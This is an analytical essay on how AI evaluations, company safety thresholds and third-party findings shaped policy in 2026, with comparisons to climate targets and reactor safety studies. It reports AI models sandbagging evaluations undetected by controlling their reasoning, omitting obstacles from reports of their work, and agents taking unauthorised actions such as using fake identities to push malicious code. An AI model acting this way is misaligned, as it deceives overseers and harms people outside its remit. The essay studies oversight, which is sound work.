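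OpenAI both judged the safeguards and wanted to sell the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can control its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, better than Sol could. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. This ability weakens one of the safeguards behind the release, and it could also make a later model look safely below a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. Reaching the top level for the first time is a good reason to revise the rules, but it is also when the company has most to gain from loosening them.

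OpenAI had released a model that crossed its highest capability threshold, but in late September it held back the next one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it did so because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. The framework has no High or Critical level for such faults of behaviour. Judgment and embarrassment about recent incidents may explain the decision to withhold the model better than any score.

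In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also Critical in cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The new version may have been much better than the withheld one, but OpenAI didn't state a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

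### A promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. It dropped that promise in its February 2026 policy. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same test result could therefore lead to a pause in one year and not in another, depending on how close a competitor was.

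A serious argument for this change is that if Anthropic stops alone and a less careful company takes the lead, the pause may make the world no safer. But Anthropic's executives could have foreseen this in 2023, since the promise mattered only if it required them to stop when others did not. If Tegmark is right that company heads are trapped in a race, they will keep such promises only until doing so would put them behind their competitors.

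Anthropic has accepted less burdensome consequences, even on uncertain evidence. In May 2025, it applied stricter security and filters against misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had not established that it had. This was a sensible response to uncertain measurement. The burden was also manageable, because Anthropic could still release the model with the added protections. OpenAI treated Astra similarly, but with a greater burden on the company. Neither case shows that a company would obey a threshold that kept it out of the market for a year.

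### What companies did with other people's findings

Outsiders run many of the tests, and companies can more easily ignore their findings. The most thorough study of what happens to these findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

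| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate and documented company response | 25 |

Each of the 211 adverse findings had to rest on empirical evidence and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance. They counted a company response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. By this standard, 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%) had no adequate response. The researchers also found effects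 on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because the study counts no response when an evaluator privately warns a company of a flaw and the company fixes it without giving credit. Companies have reason to stay silent, since a public admission may help attackers or people suing them. For most of the significant findings to have led to a change, companies would have to have quietly acted on 65 of the 154. That is possible, though nobody outside the companies can check. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to the latest findings.

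Some inaction may be reasonable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know how much results reveal outside a test's particular settings. A company may decide that a flaw found in an artificial scenario will not affect its customers. But it could explain that decision publicly, which would give other people much more information than saying nothing.

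The policy figure is easier to interpret because binding government action is usually public. The rate of one case in 211 fits Weiss's view that instrumental use is rare. The other 39 suggest that governments notice evaluation findings, even if they seldom issue orders in response.

### Do people learn to ignore results?

Leicht warned in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that each evaluation with no effect on a model's release makes the next one less influential. When he wrote, no country required a model to achieve particular results before release, and evaluators rarely recommended for or against one. He thought that alarming results in these conditions could mean either that the models were seriously dangerous and evaluators should have been demanding that companies stop, or that the results only showed where the technology was heading and the alarm was overdone. A sceptic could later say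 that evaluators had worried about o1, OpenAI had released it anyway, and nothing terrible had happened.

Weather forecasting provides some evidence for this kind of effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%. The obvious explanation is that people who had sheltered for nothing were slower to shelter again. AI companies are in a different position because they would lose money by heeding a warning, and other people may bear much of the harm if they ignore it.

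The Belfer study shows that visible responses are rare, but a single rate for 2023 to 2026 can't show whether they are becoming rarer. Comparing response rates for similar findings year by year in the researchers' data could help test Leicht's claim. OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 counts against the strongest version of that claim. After more than three years in which most significant findings had no documented response, the company delayed and restricted one model and withheld the next. But it was acting largely on its own tests, soon after its agents had hacked another company. That incident may have restored attention that had declined through years of ignored results.

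A weaker version of Leicht's claim is more convincing. Companies and the public can get used to models being released before outside testers have finished, even if people still take some results seriously. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and criticises the fact that companies have no obligation to listen to such evaluators anyway.

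*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum essay, argues that there is a more basic fault, because evaluators assume that a company may continue until somebody shows that its system is dangerous. This leaves the burden of proof with the public, whereas drug regulators require a manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The essay is right that a test which finds no danger is weak evidence of safety, and AISI itself warns that its evaluations are not comprehensive safety assessments. But a threshold can also shift the burden to the company. Under OpenAI's framework, once a model reaches High, the company must show that its safeguards are sufficient. The weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has shown this.

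### Two degrees

Climate policy has had a well-known threshold, 2°C of warming, for much longer. In the 1970s, the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. He called his method of setting a limit deeply unsatisfactory. In 1995, scientific advisers to the German government arrived at 2°C by taking the highest average temperature of the recent geological past and adding half a degree. European environment ministers adopted the figure in 1996, governments accepted it at United Nations talks in Cancún in 2010, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 set the goal of staying "well below" it. A year later, the climate scientist Reto Knutti and colleagues observed that no scientific assessment had clearly justified 2°C as a safe level.

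The number still proved very useful, partly because scientists could convert it into something people control. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. For a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, the world could emit about 1,150 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, or about 29 years of emissions at roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. Anyone could compare a government's energy plan with that budget. Nobody can convert a time horizon this way, because nobody knows how much training, or what kind, would keep the risk from AI below an agreed level.

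Emissions kept rising anyway, from about 24 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 1996 to 33 billion in 2010 and 38 billion in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project. But growth slowed from about 2.3% a year between 1996 and 2010 to about 0.9% a year between 2010 and 2025. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from more than 3°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The target probably contributed to both changes by giving governments and investors a common aim, but cheaper solar power would have reduced emissions without it.

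The temperature limit could organise the debate without binding anyone. It applies to the whole planet, so no single government can exceed it, and the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own contribution and sets no penalty for missing it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, instead limited how much of certain chemicals each country could produce and consume, and restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Countries have since phased out almost 99% of those chemicals, though their task was easier because industry found affordable substitutes.

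A number needs to be memorable and roughly relevant to organise a debate, but people don't have to agree that it is right. To bind a decision, it must apply to a specific party, under a procedure that also covers doubtful cases, with a consequence that the party cannot waive. Compute thresholds have so far come closest to meeting these conditions, but they mostly require only tests and reports. Company thresholds can require more, including a halt, but the company decides whether it has crossed one and can withdraw the requirement, as Anthropic's change of policy shows.

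A modest way to require more of companies would be to make them reply to evaluators' findings. The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following up, like those in transport and other industries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can't order anyone to adopt its safety recommendations. But when it sends one to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days by law to say whether it will comply and to explain any refusal. Leicht proposes that each AI evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, which would give companies something definite to answer. A company could still refuse, but it would have to give its reasons before anyone knew whether the evaluator was right.

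## How measures are disputed, withheld or used as a reason to wait

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's first AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. People disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is incomplete.

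Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen colleagues argued for "evidence-based AI policy" in 2024, and developed the argument with three more researchers in 2025. They want policy to rest on credible evidence that officials can act on. There is no settled way to decide which findings about AI are credible, or to combine findings that conflict. The group recommends focusing on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a chatbot's instructions for making a poison are no better than those on the web, restricting the chatbot will achieve little.

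The 2024 version said that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Researchers can readily count a model's openly racist remarks, but the subtler biases that remain after training has removed those remarks are harder to measure. Companies also choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. There is also no record of dangers that have not yet occurred. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting warnings.

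A high standard of proof can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design fault may count against the company in court. If regulators act only on documented dangers, a company can protect itself from regulation as well as lawsuits by documenting nothing.

Casper and colleagues also object that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. They print three quotations with the subject removed, which makes them hard to tell apart, and invite readers to guess where each came from. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from Lofgren's letter about AI.

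However, similar wording is weak evidence that the speakers are making the same mistake. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was disputing a harm that had killed a great many people. AI has no comparable record of causing catastrophes. The comparison with tobacco fits better when a company has internal data about a harm and doesn't publish it.

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 proposal had not disclosed their business ties in it. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The group's 2025 version does list such ties.

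### Where the two sides agree

The two groups agree on several points despite their dispute. Both cite tobacco and fossil fuels as cases in which industries exploited uncertainty. Bommasani's group wants companies to test models before release, tell the public more about their safety practices and monitor harms afterwards. It also wants legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Most of these measures are among the 15 regulatory goals that Casper and colleagues propose. Both groups conclude that a shortage of evidence is a reason to adopt policies that produce more of it.

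Casper and colleagues justify this by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what companies may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition facts label is process regulation. Limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the ban, but it makes the label more useful. By this distinction, California's SB 53 is mostly process regulation, whereas the bill Newsom vetoed would also have forbidden the release of some models.

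Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against 15 policy goals as of February 2025. They judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals and the United States only one, a government institute for AI. None of the seven fully required an independent assessment of a model's risks.

The two groups still differ on testing before release. Bommasani's group wants governments to "incentivize" it, whereas Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. Bommasani's group also warns against relying entirely on training compute to decide which companies a rule covers. Casper and colleagues accept compute thresholds for process rules, where a mistake places little burden on a company.

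Standardised measures do not settle how much evidence would justify an expensive restriction, such as a halt to training. Bommasani's group offers a partial answer in "if-then" rules, which fix in advance what a government will do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on the response, and a sceptic who is sure the evidence will never appear gives up very little by accepting such a rule. The rules also help distinguish a request for evidence from an excuse for delay. If a minister who wants to wait can't say which result would change her mind, or names a harder one each time a model reaches the last, more testing is unlikely to persuade her.

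### One result, two readings

An if-then rule works only if both sides can agree that the condition has been met. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested AI agents in 122 runs and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to persuade the person who approved changes. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, and it said the set-up did not reflect commercial use.

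This is an example of what Leicht calls the "rabbit-duck problem", since the fake identities will alarm one side and the missing safeguards will reassure the other. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, he argues that both readings are often too simple. A model may gain a dangerous ability merely because it has become more capable in general, which need not be alarming. But users also give models reckless instructions, and a model that could commit sabotage after one bad prompt is not fit for wide release.

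The disagreement makes legal thresholds hard to write. Suppose a law barred a model from the internet once it showed "scheming", or secretly working against its developers. Leicht expects safety advocates to say that a model meets the threshold as soon as testers elicit such behaviour, and opponents of regulation to dismiss the same tests as toy examples.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) suggests that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what the test measured and whether the two match. The paper discusses companies that cite a multiple-choice science test as proof of "graduate-level reasoning", but the questions are just as useful for alarming claims. AISI's result supports the claim that Mythos 5 can take such actions when its safeguards are off, but not any claim about how often it would do so for an ordinary customer.

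The questions can't determine which of those claims a law should address. A regulator worried that criminals will steal a model should want it tested without safeguards, because a thief could remove them, while one worried about customers should want the product tested as sold. A threshold that specifies these conditions leaves much less room to dispute what a result means, because both sides must argue about the conditions before the test instead of after.

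Comparing models under the same conditions also helps. Anthropic later ran simulations in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. Readers who find 30% appalling and sceptics who find the simulation contrived can both accept that the newer model did much better on the same test.

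### Objections to the evaluators

When people can't agree on what a result means, they often scrutinise whoever produced it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to both effective altruism and the companies they would be policing. Some White House officials and AI executives also considered the existing testing groups too close to the leading companies.

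Most of the evidence for these ties concerns individuals' connections. One of the lead outside investigators of the July hacking is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to testing their models.

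Critics can attribute an alarming result from METR to its evaluators' beliefs about catastrophe, and a reassuring one to their friends in the industry. Neither accusation shows that a particular result is wrong, but together they let people reject almost any result without examining it.

Leicht is more concerned that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy organisations that campaign for compulsory evaluations. The campaigners can therefore appear to be securing work for their sister organisations. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed and was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI evaluations. Hendrycks' conflict of interest was resolved, but Leicht thinks it had arguably already reduced political support for the bill.

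Leicht proposes that evaluators become ordinary businesses with no policy agenda, and that government institutes and civil society groups decide what to commission from them. This would answer the complaint about campaigning, but it would still matter a great deal who pays the evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies, which are also businesses, gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed, while taking fees from the banks that issued them. Leicht acknowledges that the commercial market covers a narrower range of risks, which is why philanthropists came to fund tests for more distant dangers.

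Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Rivals would have the skill to find faults and no reason to overlook them, but they would have a reason to exaggerate them. Companies would also be reluctant to show their newest models to competitors.

Almost everyone who can do this work has some connection to the industry or its critics, so a better protection is to publish enough that outsiders can check the work and rely less on trust. Witkin and Fithian could criticise METR's time-horizon graph without trusting METR, because it had published enough for them to examine its method and data. Evaluators working inside a company usually can't publish that much.

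### What companies let evaluators see

The simplest way for a company to prevent an unwelcome result is to refuse the test. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision worried people at AISI and elsewhere in the British government, according to Ticong, who relays the report. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Neither side said whether AISI would get the model later.

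AISI previously had much better access. A year earlier, Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had changed its defences in response to their findings. Testing after release can still find faults, but by then customers are already using the model.

Anthropic's reasons for the refusal are unclear. It had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. The refusal came a few weeks after AISI reported the unauthorised actions, which could look like retaliation. It could equally have followed from Anthropic's decision to pause some outside hacking tests while it tightened its containment of the models.

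Voluntary access can distort the public record even if every published result is accurate. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious fault, and that companies suspect this and withhold half of those 20 from testing. Evaluators will then test 90 models and find the fault in ten, or 11%, when the true rate is 20%. Nobody outside the companies could tell from the results that any models were missing. A published list of refusals would at least show how large the gap might be.

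Companies can also give evaluators access and then restrict what they publish. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes deep access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, although OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, whose work computers never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information.

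METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said they had not intended the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, and they expected later evaluations to be more open. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of a monitor's weaknesses could help a person or a model evade it. But it also prevents readers from judging whether the summary is fair. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

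METR has worked under different terms at other times. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. Readers can't see what was removed, but they have METR's assurance about it. In June, METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. This arrangement is worse because readers can't know what an evaluator would have written without it.

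### Employee-like access

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff will work inside the company, mostly assessing whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would catch them if they did not.

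Critics said that this fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

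Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves who is on the assessors' teams and which staff they can speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The article compares these terms with a standard METR proposed in October, under which outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It also reports that the outsiders investigating the July hacking spent only six days on site in total and had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

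The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments, but his *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. This omission is serious because OpenAI's framework depends heavily on the company's own judgment of when a model has crossed a threshold.

The rules on publication are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights.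 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under, though Mowshowitz notes that Transluce won't be able to share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Meta-transparency helps protect readers from a misleading report, because those who know where the gaps are can trust the conclusions less. But OpenAI may still remove the evidence behind a finding, so a sceptic can't check it by repeating the analysis, as Fithian did with METR's data. These assessments will therefore resemble expert testimony more than a standardised measure, and objections to the evaluators' funding and friendships will matter more.

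### The reactor study of 1975

Nuclear engineers had a similar argument over a measure of risk in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the three-year study, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. His team listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and the safety systems that should respond to each. They estimated how often every part would fail, mostly from records of equipment such as pumps and valves, and multiplied the probabilities along each path to an accident. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path melts the core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding up all the paths gave about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

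The study's executive summary turned this into an easily repeated comparison. With 100 reactors running, according to the summary, an accident that killed at least 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that did so, roughly once in a million years. Critics objected that the comparison counted only early deaths and left out later cancers. They also objected to multiplying failure probabilities, which can make an accident look far too unlikely if one cause disables several systems at once. A single cause had nearly done so in March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a candle to look for air leaks, started a fire that damaged the cables of several safety systems.

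The same mistake is easy to make with AI safeguards. If a model lets through one forbidden request in 12 and a separate filter misses one in 10, only one in 120 will get past both if requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter. If they are more likely to, the combined failure rate will be higher.

The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In September 1978, the group reported that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It called the summary a poor description of the full report. It also praised the method and recommended that the NRC use it more. The reviewers could judge the summary separately from the analysis because they had the full report, including the long technical appendices. Readers of METR and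 Redwood's public summary do not have the full analysis behind it.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Before the accident, regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, although Rasmussen's team had found that smaller leaks and human error contributed more to the risk.

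Investigators of the accident urged the NRC to make more use of the study's methods, and in 1988 the NRC asked the operators of every American nuclear plant to look for its weak points in a similar way. The accident gave much less support to the study's main estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident, so the estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance that a core melt would have happened by then. A single accident can't refute such an estimate, but it gives little reason to think the estimate overstated the risk. Engineers could still use the analysis to decide what to repair first, because they can often identify a plant's weakest system even when its total risk is uncertain.

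## Measurements, demonstrations and incidents in the policy changes of 2026

Between March and November 2026, the US government went from opposing most AI regulation to planning tests of new models' hacking skills, OpenAI paused some of its training, and the head of Anthropic called for slower progress. Evaluators published results throughout this period, but the timing alone doesn't show that their results caused these changes. Political scientists check causal claims about single cases with a method called process tracing, which works much like a detective's inquiry.

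To work out what caused a policy decision, researchers put the events in order, because a report can't have caused a decision made before it was published. They find out what the decision-makers knew at the time and what reasons they gave. Then they work out what each rival explanation predicts and look for details that fit one much better than the others. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes two useful tests. An explanation that fails a "hoop test", for instance because the supposed cause came too late, is ruled out, but passing the test doesn't confirm it. Finding a "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation, but not finding one doesn't refute it.

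Public statements are usually weak evidence of what influenced a policy, because officials may cite evidence for a position they already held. A memo showing that a minister opposed a policy the day before she saw a test score and supported it the day after would be much stronger evidence. Few memos from 2026 are public, so most of the conclusions below rest on dates, stated reasons and the wording of documents.

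### Claude Mythos Preview

On 20 March, the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would give American companies largely free rein, to stay ahead of China. The White House still wanted federal agencies to have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models and their implications for national security. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) contrasts the framework with the mood a month later, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April.

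Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

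Most of this evidence consists of demonstrations. Other engineers could check a flaw once Anthropic had published the details, but the count of "thousands" of flaws didn't come from a fixed procedure that anyone could apply to a rival's model. Officials could also infer that Anthropic probably believed its own warning, since it gave up sales by withholding the model. That inference isn't entirely safe, because Anthropic also gained a reputation for having the most powerful model.

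AISI published a standardised measure within about a week. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in three of its ten runs. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for that success rate is about 7% to 65%. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of its ten runs. If the two models were equally capable, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three completed runs were Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which gives a fuller picture of the improvement.

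AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### What officials knew and cited

AISI's published scores cannot explain the first American responses, which came before the scores were published. About a week before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about the security of AI models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), relaying CNBC. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes a call like this as a reaction to what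 the Anthropic model could do, and reports Vance's message as "We all need to work together on this."

Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, then summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) dates the meeting to Tuesday 7 April, the day of the announcement, while GZERO Media dates it three days later. AISI published its results after the 7th, so they could have played a part only if AISI had shared them privately.

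The same dates suggest that Anthropic's public decision to withhold the model was not the first cause, because the company had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with American officials before the public heard of it. The officials were therefore probably alarmed by what Anthropic told them the model could do. They had little chance to check. GZERO Media reported that even the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, still had no access to the model in late April.

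Their public statements fit this account. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, quote Bessent as saying in April that "this new Anthropic model is very powerful" and that some banks were better defended than others. In an interview reported in Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026), Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in May that the White House was studying a process for releasing models that might create vulnerabilities only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (the FDA approves American medicines). Neither official appears to have cited a score.

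British officials used AISI's evaluation of Mythos. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI could now do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. They said businesses must also change how they respond. The letter cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Natalie Black of the communications regulator Ofcom also linked to the evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services, and told them to expect follow-up on their progress.

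The British letters show what an official evaluator adds. Ministers could cite their own institute instead of repeating a company's claims about its own product, which made their warning to businesses easier to defend. We can't tell whether the evaluation prompted the warning, since Anthropic's announcement was already a week old and ministers might have written anyway.

Withholding Mythos Preview may have mattered more than its scores for what followed in Washington. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities by early May, but it names Mythos, "withheld from public use due to safety concerns", as the first model to trigger panic. If officials had been responding to scores alone, GPT-5.5 should have caused similar alarm, though the comparison is imperfect because they were already working on a response when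 it came out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics thought people should calm down about Mythos, because GPT-5.5 was on a par with it on a range of hacking benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

### The order that Trump signed twelve days late

The White House had earlier work to build on in April. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing one of two sources, that a plan for the Pentagon to test models for government use was in the works before the release of Mythos. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also has voluntary agreements to test companies' models before release, a process that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces to the Biden administration. So Mythos probably revived and enlarged an existing idea, a smaller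 effect than the headlines about a U-turn suggest.

The planned executive order would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, while some of the invited executives were still travelling to Washington. He told reporters that he did not want to risk America's lead over China and everyone else, according to Binkley and O'Brien. CIO Dive, a trade publication, attributes the decision to industry pushback.

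On 2 June, Trump signed an order that Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls nearly identical to the abandoned draft. The main known difference is that the 90-day period was cut to 30 days, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. David Sacks, who left his post as White House AI adviser in March but still advised the president, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

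The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions neither Mythos nor AISI. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking capabilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Companies may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

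The American government thus responded to a set of demonstrations by ordering a standardised measure. This is close to what Weiss would have expected, since officials wanted the measurement only once they had agreed there was a problem. But because the benchmark is classified, critics can't rerun it or reject one of its assumptions, which is how a standardised measure was supposed to settle arguments. Even the engineers who build a model may not know the threshold.

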